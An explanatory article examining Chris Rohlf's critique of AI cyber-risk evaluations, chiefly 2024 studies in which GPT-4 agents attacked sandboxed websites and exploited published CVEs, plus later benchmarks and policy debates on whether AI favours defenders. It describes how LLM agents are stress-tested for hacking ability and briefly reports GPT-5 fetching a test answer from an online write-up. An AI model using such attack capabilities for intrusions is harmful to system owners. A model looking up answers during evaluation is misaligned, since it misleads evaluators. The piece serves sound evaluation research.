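# Chris Rohlf's critique of AI cyber risk assessments

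## Who Chris Rohlf is and what cyber risk assessments measure

Chris Rohlf is a software and security engineer who argues that tests of AI hacking ability often show much less than people conclude from them. These tests are the core of a cyber risk assessment, in which an assessor gives a language model a hacking task, records how well it does, and judges how dangerous the model would be if an attacker used it. Developers use these judgments when deciding whether to release a model, and lawmakers use them when considering whether to restrict one.

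Rohlf accepts that AI is changing computer security and expects defenders to gain more from it than attackers. His complaint is that AI researchers with little security experience tend to skip the steps between a test result and a claim of danger.

### Career and employer

Rohlf has worked in cybersecurity since 2003, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre where he is a non-resident fellow on the CyberAI Project. Much of his work has been on software written in C and C++, where a small programming mistake can let an outsider read or overwrite a program's memory. On his website, Root Cause, he lists flaws he found in Firefox, Internet Explorer, Chrome, Safari and Opera, many from around 2010. He has also been on the board that reviews content for Black Hat, a large security conference, since 2012.

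He still does this kind of work. In *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server*, Rohlf (2025) examined part of GGML, the library that does the arithmetic for llama.cpp, a program for running language models. He wrote a fuzzer for it, a tool that feeds a program malformed input to make it fail, and fixed some of the bugs it found.

In June 2025, the AI Policy Podcast episode *AI, Cybersecurity, and Securing Model Weights with Miles Brundage and Chris Rohlf* introduced Rohlf as a security engineer at Meta. His own career page mentions only "a big tech company", and his CSET profile, as of July 2026, lists no employer besides CSET. His job at Meta is therefore certain only for mid-2025.

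Meta had a stake in this debate because it released its Llama models as open weights, which let anyone download a model's numerical parameters and run or alter it without going through Meta. By April 2024 thousands of developers were adapting and shrinking models like Llama, as the computer scientist Erik Meijer told Fortune (2024). A company cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so a rule against releasing models with dangerous hacking skills would have affected Meta more than a firm that only rents out access. Meta also had its own test suite for this risk, CyberSecEval. In a 2025 job advertisement, *Security Engineer, AI Security Threat Analysis and Reporting*, Meta listed using the suite to enable the "safe release" of all its language models among its security team's aims.

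Readers should know about that interest, but it does not settle whether the arguments are sound. Anyone can check, without trusting Rohlf or Meta, whether a free tool finds the same flaws as an AI system or whether a single web search turns up a published solution. The research he criticized also did not always make Meta look bad. ITPro's *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped* reported that in one of the two papers he reviewed in 2024, only OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded at anything, while the open models, including Meta's, failed.

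### Finding a flaw, writing an exploit, breaking in

People use "hacking" for several different jobs, and a model can be good at one of them and poor at the next.

The first job is finding a vulnerability, a flaw in a program's design or code that someone can use to compromise it. In *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, an August 2025 article for CSET, Rohlf writes that most vulnerabilities discovered each year are variants of known patterns, which suits language models because they are good at recognising patterns. Other vulnerabilities can't be traced to a single line of code. Lawfare explains that Spectre, which became public in 2018, arose from pieces of hardware and software that each worked correctly but together let attackers read secret data. A test that asks a model to mark pieces of code as "vulnerable" or "safe" would miss a flaw like that.

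Known flaws usually receive an entry in a public catalogue, called a CVE, with an identifying number and a short description. Rohlf found CVE-2010-4577, a flaw in the way Chrome 8 and Safari 5 read font definitions on web pages. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A one-day vulnerability is already public, but attackers can still exploit it because some systems lack the patch. Testing with one-days is very different from testing with zero-days, because someone else has already found the flaw and often published an explanation of it.

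The next step is to write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to make a system do something it should not. Some exploits are much harder to write than others. Rohlf's CSET article gives command injection, in which an attacker inserts a command into a web application's input, as an easy example. It often takes a few lines of code, and the attacker can fail and try again because web applications tend to handle errors gracefully. His hard example is a "use-after-free" flaw in a web browser, where the program keeps using memory it has already released. To exploit one, an attacker may have to arrange the browser's memory in advance, take control, and then repair the program's state so that it keeps running. Browsers and operating systems also have defences that do not appear in the vulnerable code, such as shuffling the positions of a program's parts in memory.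 A model may have to run the program and observe it to get past them.

In August 2025, Rohlf judged that models generally became less reliable as exploits became more complex, and that none could write the hard ones in a single attempt without examples or testing. That judgement now looks dated, because the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox security patches. For comparison with humans, Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant that found 16 of 25 publicly known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

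Besides having an exploit, an attacker has to find a target that runs the vulnerable software, deliver the exploit to it and avoid detection, all of which, Anthropic notes, take time and resources. The attacker usually then has to move from the first machine to the ones that hold something valuable. Anthropic adds that a shortage of experts historically held up exploit writing more than any other step. That is a good reason to test for it, but testing only that step leaves out the rest of the intrusion.

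These distinctions affect whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The LessWrong post *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) argues that AI discovery of zero-days will favour defenders in the long run, after a rough period in 2026 and 2027 while patches spread slowly, but that AI exploit-writing mostly favours attackers. Rohlf sees a little more defensive value in exploit-writing, because a defender can use an exploit to check whether a patch closed the hole, though a failed exploit does not prove that the program is safe.

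### How assessors test a model

Assessors need systems they can lawfully attack, so they usually build their own. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) test, the contestant must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. CTFs began as contests for people, and scoring them takes no judgement because the contestant either has the string or doesn't. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines for attempting a complete intrusion. Critics call a test system a toy target when it lacks the complexity and defences of a system in real use.

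The contestant is now usually an agent, a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. The tools affect how to interpret the result, because an agent with web search can look up a published exploit, while one without it has to work the exploit out or remember it from training.

None of these tests measures uplift by itself. Uplift is the extra ability that an attacker or defender gains from AI, beyond what existing tools and information already provide. To measure it, an assessor needs a baseline, which is the result without the AI system. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without, and the researchers compare their results. Such studies need volunteers and time, so most assessors run the model alone instead.

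### From a test score to harm

A claim of danger that starts from a test score usually relies on a chain of inference:

model passes test → model has skill → attacker gains uplift → harm becomes likelier

An invented example shows how each arrow can fail. Suppose a lab sets up 15 small online shops, each with a common type of flaw, and hides a string in every customer database. An agent retrieves 12 of the 15 strings, and a newspaper reports that AI can now rob online shops.

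Suppose first that the laboratory took its shops from a popular training course, and that former students have posted the solutions online. The laboratory rewrites the shops so that those solutions no longer work and runs the agent again. This time the agent gets only three strings, so most of its original score came from memory or search. It can still reuse a known attack, which may be useful to a criminal, but it has not shown that it can work out an attack on a shop it has never seen. Even without leaked solutions, the score could mislead if the laboratory's shops lacked the login limits and monitoring of real shops.

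Now suppose that the skill is genuine and the agent also gets 12 strings from the 15 rewritten shops. A free scanning program run on the same shops gets 11. The agent's success rate is 80%, but an attacker who already uses the scanner gains only one shop from it, an uplift of about seven percentage points. A beginner who cannot operate the scanner and would have managed two shops alone gains ten. A model therefore has no single uplift figure, because uplift depends on who is attacking and what they had before. Readers cannot work it out for any attacker from a report that gives only the 80%.

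Even a large uplift need not produce much harm. Suppose that beginners can each break into ten more shops. If the shops leave card numbers with a payment company, their databases may hold little worth stealing. Attacking hundreds of shops in a day may also set off alarms that slower attacks would not. And the firms that write the shop software can run the same agent before release and fix the flaws it finds. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* made a similar forecast about phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up access. It expected AI to combine the reach of mass phishing with the persuasiveness of messages tailored to one victim, but still predicted only a limited increase in intrusions, because attackers may hold back to avoid detection. That prediction relied on defenders continuing to improve.

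The chain can also make a model look safer than it is. If the laboratory gives the agent ten minutes per shop and no browser, it may record two strings and conclude that the model is harmless, while a criminal would give the same agent a browser and a week. Nearly all of Rohlf's objections are to overstated risk, although he said that better browser tools would probably have fixed one 2024 failure. In either direction, a faulty step leaves the conclusion unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

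### What Rohlf has written

Most of the relevant pieces appeared on Rohlf's own site.

- 23 September 2023: *AI Code Generation and Cyber Security Retrospective*. Rohlf rereads his 2021 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, in which he had warned that code-writing AI might strengthen less sophisticated attackers. Two years on, he writes that this "nightmare scenario" has fortunately not come to pass. He still believes that AI holds more promise for defenders than for attackers, but adds that this may not always be true.
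- 19 February 2024: *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, a review of *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024). The main objections are the missing comparison with existing tools and the lack of published detail.
- 21 April 2024: *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, a review of *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* by Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024). Here Rohlf argues that the agent could find ready-made exploits online.
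- 6 October 2024: *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma*. The target is "alarmist narratives" that overlook what defenders gain. Rohlf grants that a model able to find zero-days would also be useful to attackers.
- 8 February 2025: *The definition of cyber "defense"*. Rohlf criticises AI governance discussions for counting too few people as defenders.
- August 2025: the CSET article on the vulnerability lifecycle, mostly an explainer, which takes issue with the common view that only attackers have a use for exploits.

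Rohlf has criticized people for overlooking cyber risks as well as for exaggerating them. In a July 2025 post on Bluesky, he wrote that articles on AI and cybersecurity showed "an extreme lack of imagination" and asked why nobody was rehearsing a scenario in which government hackers quietly tamper with the software that prepares text for language models.

Rohlf's two detailed reviews cover academic papers by an overlapping group of researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Neither covers a risk report from an AI laboratory or a government institute, and the index on his own site lists no review of one through November 2025. Others can apply his standards to those reports, but the conclusions would be their own.

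## Two 2024 papers on AI hacking and Rohlf's objections

Rohlf's two reviews concern experiments that the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues ran at the University of Illinois on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Newer models are far stronger, so the scores are outdated, but the problems in interpreting them still apply because assessors build tests in much the same way.

### Fifteen test websites and fifty real ones

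For the February 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues built websites with 15 vulnerabilities in a sandbox, closed off from real users. They rated four easy, six medium and five hard. The easy ones included SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The hard ones included a version of the same attack on a site that returns no error messages.

The agent was GPT-4 with a browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking. The researchers told it to hack the site without naming the flaw, and stopped it after ten minutes. They ran five tries per flaw and counted a flaw as exploited if at least one try worked. GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws, or 73.3%. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight open models exploited none.

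Fang and colleagues then tested the agent on about 50 real websites that they picked because they looked old and poorly maintained. The agent found one flaw, cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. Rohlf emphasizes this result but slightly overstates it. He writes that the flaw was not exploitable, whereas Fang and colleagues say only that the site recorded no personal information and that they found no concrete harm.

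The results of 11 in 15 on the test sites and one in 50 on real sites are not comparable, because every test site had a flaw and nobody knows how many of the real ones did. If only two of them did, finding one would be a respectable result. Checking the same 50 sites with a scanner or a human tester would have given some idea of how many were flawed, but the paper reports no such comparison.

### One success in five

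The 73.3% figure depends heavily on the scoring rule. The agent succeeded in 32 of all 75 tries, or 42.7%. The paper lists the success rate for each flaw, so readers can calculate what the score would have been under stricter rules.

| Successful tries required, out of five | Flaws counted as hacked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| 2 | 8 of 15 | 53% |
| 3 | 6 of 15 | 40% |
| 4 | 5 of 15 | 33% |
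| 5 | 2 of 15 | 13% |

If an agent has a 20% chance of hacking a site on each of five independent tries, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The agent therefore gets in at least once about 67% of the time, so the site will usually count as hacked even though most tries fail. In three of the 11 successes, only one of the five tries worked. Five tries are also too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

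Fang and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that an attacker only has to get in once. Rohlf's point that web applications tolerate failed attacks partly supports them, and he adds that a public site may receive tens of thousands of similar requests within minutes. A few failed tries would hardly stand out. The rule is therefore reasonable for a patient attacker, as long as the reader knows how many tries the agent had and any rival tool gets the same number.

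Rohlf also calls the success rates low for a model that probably cost tens of millions of dollars to train. This is one of his weaker points, because an attacker pays to run the model, not to train it. The authors estimate the running cost at $9.81 per hacked website, including failed attempts.

### No scanner, no targets, no prompts

Rohlf's main objection to the website paper is that it has no baseline. He names two existing tools that don't appear in the paper: sqlmap, which automates SQL injection, and Burp, which tests websites for many kinds of flaw. The paper presents the attack on the site without error messages as one of the agent's more complex ones, but Rohlf says that sqlmap has long automated such attacks and that he was automating them himself more than 15 years ago. The paper compares the agent only with a human analyst, whose work it prices at about $80.

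The objection shows that the paper did not establish uplift, but not that there was none. Rohlf goes too far when he concludes that existing tools do as well as the agent, if not better, at much lower cost. He had not run those tools on the test sites, and could not have, because the sites had not been released. He does compare the agent's "function calls" with the number of requests he would expect from a scanner, and finds them similar or a little lower. But a function call is one use of a tool by the agent, and a single terminal command can send many requests. His conclusion therefore rests on professional experience, which is some evidence, but not on measurement. Four of the 15 flaws were forms of SQL injection. A beginner might not know that sqlmap is the wrong tool for the other 11, whereas the agent had to work out which attack to try on its own.

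He also objects that Fang and colleagues say almost nothing about how complicated the target sites were, what language they were written in, or how they were configured. In one example the agent "read the source code", which led Rohlf to suspect that it could see code an outside attacker usually cannot. Fang and colleagues had insisted that the websites were real and differed only in being sandboxed. Two months later, they more or less conceded the point in their next paper, where they described the same work as hacking "toy websites" and said it was limited to simple vulnerabilities.

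Rohlf's third complaint is that Fang and colleagues left their prompts and the names of the six documents out of the paper. They cited safety and offered details to researchers on request, but Rohlf found the secrecy strange because the attacks were old and well known. The omission is more serious than he suggested, because the success rate fell to as low as 13% when they removed the documents and the detailed instructions. Most of the score therefore depended on text that an ordinary reader cannot inspect. Fang and colleagues say they checked that the documents contained no specific instructions for hacking their sites, but readers cannot verify this from the paper.

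### Fifteen published flaws

For the April 2024 paper, Fang and colleagues tried to use realistic targets instead of toy ones. They collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one, ACIDRain, from an academic paper on database attacks. The affected software included WordPress plugins, a Python package and runc, which runs applications in isolated "containers". The agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and the CVE description of each flaw.

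With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) at least once in five tries, and it succeeded on 40% of individual tries. Without the description, it exploited one flaw (7%). The nine other models exploited none even with the description.

This time the researchers used a baseline of two open-source security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, neither of which found any of the flaws. But the tools were a poor comparison for the agent. They could not run on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they had to find each flaw unaided, while the agent had a description of it. A person with the same description and a search engine would have been a fairer baseline.

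Rohlf searched for public exploits and found them for 11 of the flaws. The US government's National Vulnerability Database links to them, and he notes that the relevant page was often the first Google result. Most of the exploits were only a few lines long. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had acted as an "intelligent scanner and crawler" that joined up existing content and code, and had not shown that it could devise exploits.

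### Lookup or reasoning

The 87% score could have two explanations. The agent may have searched for each flaw, found someone else's exploit and adapted it, or it may have worked out the attack from the description. The difference matters for security because an agent that relies on finding exploits can't attack a flaw until someone has published one for it.

Two of the experiment's results leave open whether the agent worked out the exploits itself or found them online. The agent exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. That makes it unlikely that the model was remembering the answers, but it could still have searched for them. The agent's success rate also fell from 87% to 7% when it wasn't given a description of the flaw. A description explains how the flaw works and also supplies search terms, so removing it would hurt the agent whether it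 was working out exploits or searching for them.

One less-noticed result gives some support to the lookup explanation. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five of 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If it could usually build an exploit once it knew what the flaw was, it would likely have exploited more of them. This is only weak evidence, because recognising a flaw may give the model less information than reading a full description of it.

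Rohlf's own count suggests that copying finished exploits probably does not account for the agent's whole score. If the agent succeeded on 13 flaws and only 11 had public exploits, at least two of its successes came on flaws for which he found none. The number may be higher, because one of the agent's two failures was on Hertzbeat, a monitoring program whose Chinese-language advisory, according to Rohlf, contained a sample exploit. However, Rohlf may have missed some exploits, and an academic paper on ACIDRain was available.

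To separate the two readings, the researchers could give the same agent the same descriptions twice, once with web search and once with every connection closed except the one to the target. They would use only flaws published after the model's training data ended, some with public exploits and some without. An agent that relied on lookup would do well only when it had web search and a public exploit existed, whereas losing web search would make little difference to one that relied on reasoning. Rohlf proposed part of this, writing that a true test would supply the description and no internet access.

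Logs of the agent's searches would have been an easier way to find out, but the researchers released neither logs nor code. They withheld the prompts from the public at OpenAI's request. The suspicion was reasonable. NIST, the US standards institute, has since shown GPT-5 fetching an answer from an online write-up during a test.

The missing logs are a problem for Rohlf too. He states flatly that GPT-4 was not using the CVE description alone, then says that the agent was "likely" using public exploits. His evidence supports only the more cautious claim. He knew that the agent could search and that public exploits were available, but he had not seen it open one.

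Rohlf ran a small check in which he gave GPT-4 only a CVE description. It failed to produce a working exploit because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. It is unclear which flaw he tested. He names the one in the Python package, but the missing detail, a "file descriptor", fits the runc flaw much better. He does not mention giving the model a terminal or a second try, and an agent with both might have found the detail by experiment. The check shows only that the description was incomplete for one flaw.

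### "Things AI can do" and things only AI can do

Both reviews rest on a distinction that Rohlf says his colleagues are used to hearing from him. He argues that people should not confuse what AI can do with what they can do only with AI. Software already exists to automate every stage of an attack. He thinks language models are very good at joining such tools together and scaling up slow manual work, but that this is not a new capability and does not change the balance between attackers and defenders.

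Kang would not have disputed the first half of that. Three days before Rohlf's second review, he said in Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) that the agent did not yet unlock anything "an expert human couldn't do". He was worried about nonexperts, and told Adams (2024), in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*, that he took up the subject because he expected ChatGPT to be "a big deal" for them.

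"Only with AI" is a stricter standard than uplift, because an attacker who can already write exploits still gains from a model that produces them in bulk. Rohlf himself grants that models help with scale, but it is less clear how much they helped in 2024. Fang and colleagues estimated that each exploit cost $8.80 with the agent and $25 with an expert, assuming the expert spent half an hour on it. If the expert could find a working exploit of a few lines with one search, half an hour may be far too long. Neither experiment included non-experts, so Kang's worry also went untested.

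The distinction also leaves out speed. Koshy (2024) shared the second review with evident approval in *Excellent piece by Chris Rohlf*, a post to the security mailing list Dailydave. Less than two days later, he added that what matters is how fast people can exploit a flaw compared with how fast they can patch it, and that the humans doing the patching were losing. He called this "probably an independent issue", and it is not really a rebuttal. Even if Rohlf is right that the agent copied its exploits, companies that take a month to install a patch would still be in trouble if copying took minutes.

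How much work an agent saves an attacker depends on whether an exploit is already public. If it is, the agent saves the time needed to find and adapt it. If there is only a patch or a vague description, an agent that can reason might save weeks. In 2024 there was little evidence that agents could do this. There is now, and Koshy's point has held up better than anything else in the 2024 exchange. For example, Anthropic has built exploits from Firefox patches. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the problem, before the public patch was available.

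### What the researchers did next

Kang's group does not seem to have answered Rohlf directly. Adams repeated the 73.3% figure in an article for the university on 2 May 2024, after both reviews, without mentioning any criticism.

The closest thing to a reply is one sentence in a later paper. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), including Fang and Kang, write that they "manually ensured" the agents did not search for the vulnerabilities. This addresses the exact weakness Rohlf had found, but they do not cite him or explain how they checked.

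For this paper the group replaced the single agent with a team of agents. One explores the website and plans, another assigns the work, and six specialists each try a type of attack or use a particular tool. In the paper's revised version, the agent team exploited 42% of 14 flaws within five tries and succeeded on 18% of individual tries. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws exploited about half as many within five tries, and ZAP and Metasploit again scored zero.

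All 14 flaws already had CVE entries, and the researchers call them "zero-days" because the agents did not know about them. When the first version of the paper appeared, Schneier (2024) wrote in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities* that the models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities". The researchers also gave each specialist agent five or six documents, which they describe as relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand". If that means the type of flaw, the documents were ordinary background reading, but if it means the individual flaw, they could have told the agents a lot about it. Rohlf's baseline objection also applies in a new form, because one specialist had sqlmap and the researchers do not report what sqlmap would have achieved alone. They again kept the code and prompts private, citing a request from OpenAI.

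Four of the flaws also appear in the April paper, and one of them, in the ticket reservation system alf.io, allows a rare direct comparison. Rohlf had remarked that exploiting it seemed to take a single web request. The April agent succeeded with the flaw's description and web search. The team had neither and failed because the address it needed appeared nowhere on the website, so for this flaw at least, the hard part was having the information.

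In March 2025 the group answered the complaint about secrecy by publishing the code and data for *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a test built on 40 critical flaws in real web applications. Each flaw comes with a working reference exploit, and agents can attempt it with or without the CVE description. The paper also criticises the group's 2024 tests for covering few flaws and checking for only one type of attack on each. With descriptions, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws over five tries. The flaws and the agents differ from those of April 2024, so the drop from 87% has no single explanation, but it suggests that a score can depend a lot on which flaws the researchers choose.

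Even CVE-Bench overestimated the agents' performance. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which Kang co-wrote, provides a checklist for finding faults in such tests, and applying it to CVE-Bench reduced the overestimate by 33%. Scores have since risen greatly. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, although the testers did not all follow the same protocol. The vulnerabilities in CVE-Bench became public in May and June 2024, so models trained later may have been trained on descriptions of them. This again raises the question of whether the models are looking up the answers or reasoning.

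## What policy discussions leave out and what better evidence would show

CVE-Bench and similar tests measure how well an agent can attack a target, but not how much the same model could help the people who build and protect that target. Rohlf's policy essays are mostly about this omission.

### Who counts as a defender

In his February 2025 post, Rohlf argues that people discussing AI governance often use "defenders" to mean only those who watch running systems for intrusions and respond to them. That leaves out the software and security engineers who design the code, test it and remove flaws before anyone installs it. He thinks this omission leads policymakers to misjudge which AI abilities are dangerous, and warns that a restriction based on this view could slow security teams "while doing nothing to prevent offensive uses". He names no policymaker, analyst or law, so it is hard to tell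 how common the mistake is.

An invented example shows how the omission distorts a risk estimate. Suppose a company is about to release a program with 40 flaws. Attackers working by hand would find a fifth of them, or eight. Then an AI tool appears that can find 30 of the 40 for anyone who runs it. An assessor who thinks of defenders as incident responders will see little benefit for them, because responders start work only after the release. Attackers, meanwhile, go from eight flaws to 32, finding 30 with the tool and two of the other ten by hand.

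But suppose the company's engineers run the tool first and fix 27 of the 30 flaws it finds. Attackers with the same tool then find the remaining three, plus the same two by hand. They have five flaws instead of eight, so the tool has made the program safer even though attackers have it too.

The answer depends on how many flaws the engineers fix. If they fix only 15 of the 30, attackers end up with 17, about twice as many as before AI. The engineers would have to fix 24 to bring attackers back to the number they had before. Rohlf is right that leaving out the engineers makes AI look worse than it is, but including them does not guarantee a good result.

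The engineers in this example also have a head start. With software that people already use, both sides can begin searching on the same day, and a fix protects nobody until users install it. The difficulty now seems to lie with software already in use. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that AI is speeding up discovery while repairs lag behind. In July 2026, one company's monthly security update covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206 set a month earlier, according to the trade publication CyberScoop.

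### Discovery, patching and exploitation

Rohlf made the technical case for AI-assisted engineering in his article on the vulnerability lifecycle, which CSET announced on 4 August 2025. He divided the work into discovery, patching and exploitation.

Rohlf expects agents that operate existing tools to be the most useful for discovering vulnerabilities. An agent can write the small program that connects a fuzzer to a software library, run the fuzzer, see which parts of the code its inputs never reached, and adjust the inputs. This used to take an expert a lot of tedious work. But an AI-driven fuzzer still finds only the kinds of flaw that fuzzers can find, and may miss errors that appear only when several systems interact.

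Patching is difficult because a good fix, as Rohlf explains in the CSET article, has to deal with the root cause on every path through the program without slowing the program down or breaking something else. A common mistake is to "patch the exploit", which blocks one way of using the flaw and leaves the others open. A model that checks its patch by rerunning its own exploit is especially likely to make this mistake, because the patch looks finished once that exploit fails. Some of the 27 fixes in the example above might have this problem.

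Rohlf doubted that models could write complex memory-safety exploits "zero-shot", meaning in a single attempt. A model that must answer at once can only guess how the program's data is laid out in memory while it runs, whereas an agent that can build the program, run it and inspect the crash can find out. Anthropic's Firefox exploits therefore fit his explanation of why the task was hard, even though models have since done more than he thought they could.

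### Whether defenders gain more

Rohlf has repeatedly claimed that AI will help defenders more than attackers. His boldest version is in *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), an essay on whether AI agents could obtain the money and computers to copy themselves. He predicts "significant uplift for defenders, and only marginal benefits for attackers" but gives no data for this.

In his essay on the security dilemma, Rohlf reasons from the fact that defence costs more than attack. He wrote in his 2023 retrospective that defending complex systems takes many skilled people and attacking them does not. Automation should therefore save more labour for defenders than for attackers.

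The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes much the same imbalance but reaches the opposite conclusion for the near term. An attacker needs only one way in, and AI can shorten the work of researching a target and finding a flaw. It is harder to speed up the work of defenders, who have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without disrupting anything important.

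The disagreement is largely about why defence costs so much. If the main reason is a shortage of people to read and test code, AI can do that work and Rohlf's argument holds. If the main reason is the difficulty of getting thousands of organisations to change running systems, better tools for finding flaws may just add to the number waiting to be fixed. Each explanation fits part of the job, so Rohlf's case is strongest for new software and weakest for systems such as an old hospital computer that staff are afraid to restart.

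The two views are closer over the long run. The National Academies think AI may eventually favour defenders if investment and coordination continue. Anthropic also expects defenders to win in the end, but says attackers could have the advantage first if laboratories release models carelessly. Rohlf writes about "the coming decades". A claim on that timescale could be true even if several of those years were terrible, so it is of limited help to someone deciding whether to release a model next month.

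None of this is a measurement. The National Academies' publication is a rapid expert consultation without formal findings, and it says that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating AI cyber capabilities. Other specialists disagree with Rohlf. On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Withers (2025) discussed how frontier models shift the balance towards attackers. Rohlf's CSET colleague Andrew Lohn has warned that adaptive, large-scale AI attacks could break down layered defences, according to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

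Rohlf also discussed the balance with Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, for about 14 minutes of their episode of The AI Policy Podcast. A later segment covered the debate over "AI security doomerism". The published outline does not include either guest's position.

Rohlf concedes that defences do nothing if people fail to adopt them, and that AI may create more openings for attack than it closes. He still expects partial adoption to hinder opportunistic criminals such as ransomware gangs, whose business depends on cheap attacks. There is little sign of that yet. CyberScoop cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing that the average time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That gives defenders less time to respond, though the figures do not isolate the effect of AI.

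Rohlf's 2023 remark that AI had not empowered low-skilled attackers now looks out of date, though he did say this might change. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that with the public models of 2026, anyone who can install an AI coding agent can carry out some complex hacking tasks. RAND adds that offence-only tests such as CTFs leave out the uplift to defenders, a complaint Rohlf also makes. His own evidence for that uplift in 2023 was slight. GPT-4 wrote most of a fuzzer for a piece of web-server code in a few seconds, but he doesn't report that the fuzzer found any flaws.

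Even if Rohlf is right about defenders, he suggests that better defences could create a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another. Small states can now spy on much richer ones by hacking them cheaply. Better defences would take that access away, and a tool for finding flaws looks much the same whether its owner plans to repair them or use them. Rivals might respond by racing to build or steal similar tools. This is speculative, as Rohlf acknowledges.

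### The evidence Rohlf asks for

Rohlf's standards are scattered across the two 2024 reviews and his later essays. He states some outright and only implies others in his complaints.

| Evidence | Stated or implied | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with existing tools | Stated | The website review, which names sqlmap and Burp |
| No access to published answers | Stated | The one-day review, which proposes a test without internet access |
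| Detailed description of the targets | Stated | The website review |
| Targets as complex as real systems | Implied | His emphasis on the poor result against real websites |
| Published prompts | Stated | The website review |
| Published logs | Implied | His suspicion that the agent had copied exploits, which logs could settle |
| Novel or complex flaws | Implied | His low opinion of success on old or simple ones |
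| Defensive gains counted | Stated for policy discussions, implied for tests | The February 2025 post |

Some of these standards conflict. If an assessor publishes the targets and prompts, other people can check the work, but the answers may end up in the next model's training data. The assessor could instead publish a sample and keep the rest private, or wait to publish everything until the test is no longer in use.

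Another approach is to test agents on real software with no planted flaws, which Aspen Digital's concern with real-world repair might also support. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* does this and gives the models no hints about where to look. An agent cannot look up a flaw that nobody has found. The drawback is that an agent may fail because there was nothing to find, a problem Fang and colleagues also had with their 50 real websites.

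Rohlf has not always applied these standards to results he likes. In February 2025 he gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high a slightly modified version of crackaddr, a well-known example of flawed C code, and called such reasoning models "a game changer" for one kind of code analysis. He shared the conversation, but he tested a single familiar flaw and made no comparison with another tool, which is close to what he had criticised a year earlier. This was only a social media post, though it shows that a good result can impress him.

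He does not appear to have publicly applied the standards to any named laboratory report, government report or CTF test since then.

### Two broader frameworks

Even a test that met every standard in the table would not show whether criminals would bother to use the model. Two papers from 2025 try to address this question.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) cite Rohlf in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* when they recommend comparing models with tools attackers already have. They worked at Cisco and want assessors to start with a specific misuse, then estimate how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Frequency depends on how reliable the model is and whether it saves attackers money, lets them reach more victims, requires less skill or helps them avoid detection. Damage depends on who adopts the model, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how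 many new attackers it creates.

The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails easily and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group saw attacks fall suddenly after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Perhaps phishers had lacked web addresses rather than the ability to write convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, a test of convincing writing measures the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption of language models could also explain the numbers.

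To try the framework on chat assistants, they then wrote 100 neutrally phrased technical requests of the kind an attacker might make during a break-in, such as how to search a Linux system for access keys. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of the requests but answered only 33% to 55% correctly. In an older test, the same models had complied with only 8% to 34% of openly malicious requests, so that test greatly overstated how much protection their refusals provided.

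Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the overall risk as moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques without letting complete novices carry out whole attacks. The last point is a judgement, because no novices took part and nobody attempted the 100 tasks with a search engine alone. The study therefore lacks the baseline it recommends. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that assessors should test widely as an early warning, because nobody can predict which abilities attackers will adopt. They reply that researchers still have to set priorities. That is fair, but an assessor who skips a test because criminals show no interest today may not notice when that changes.

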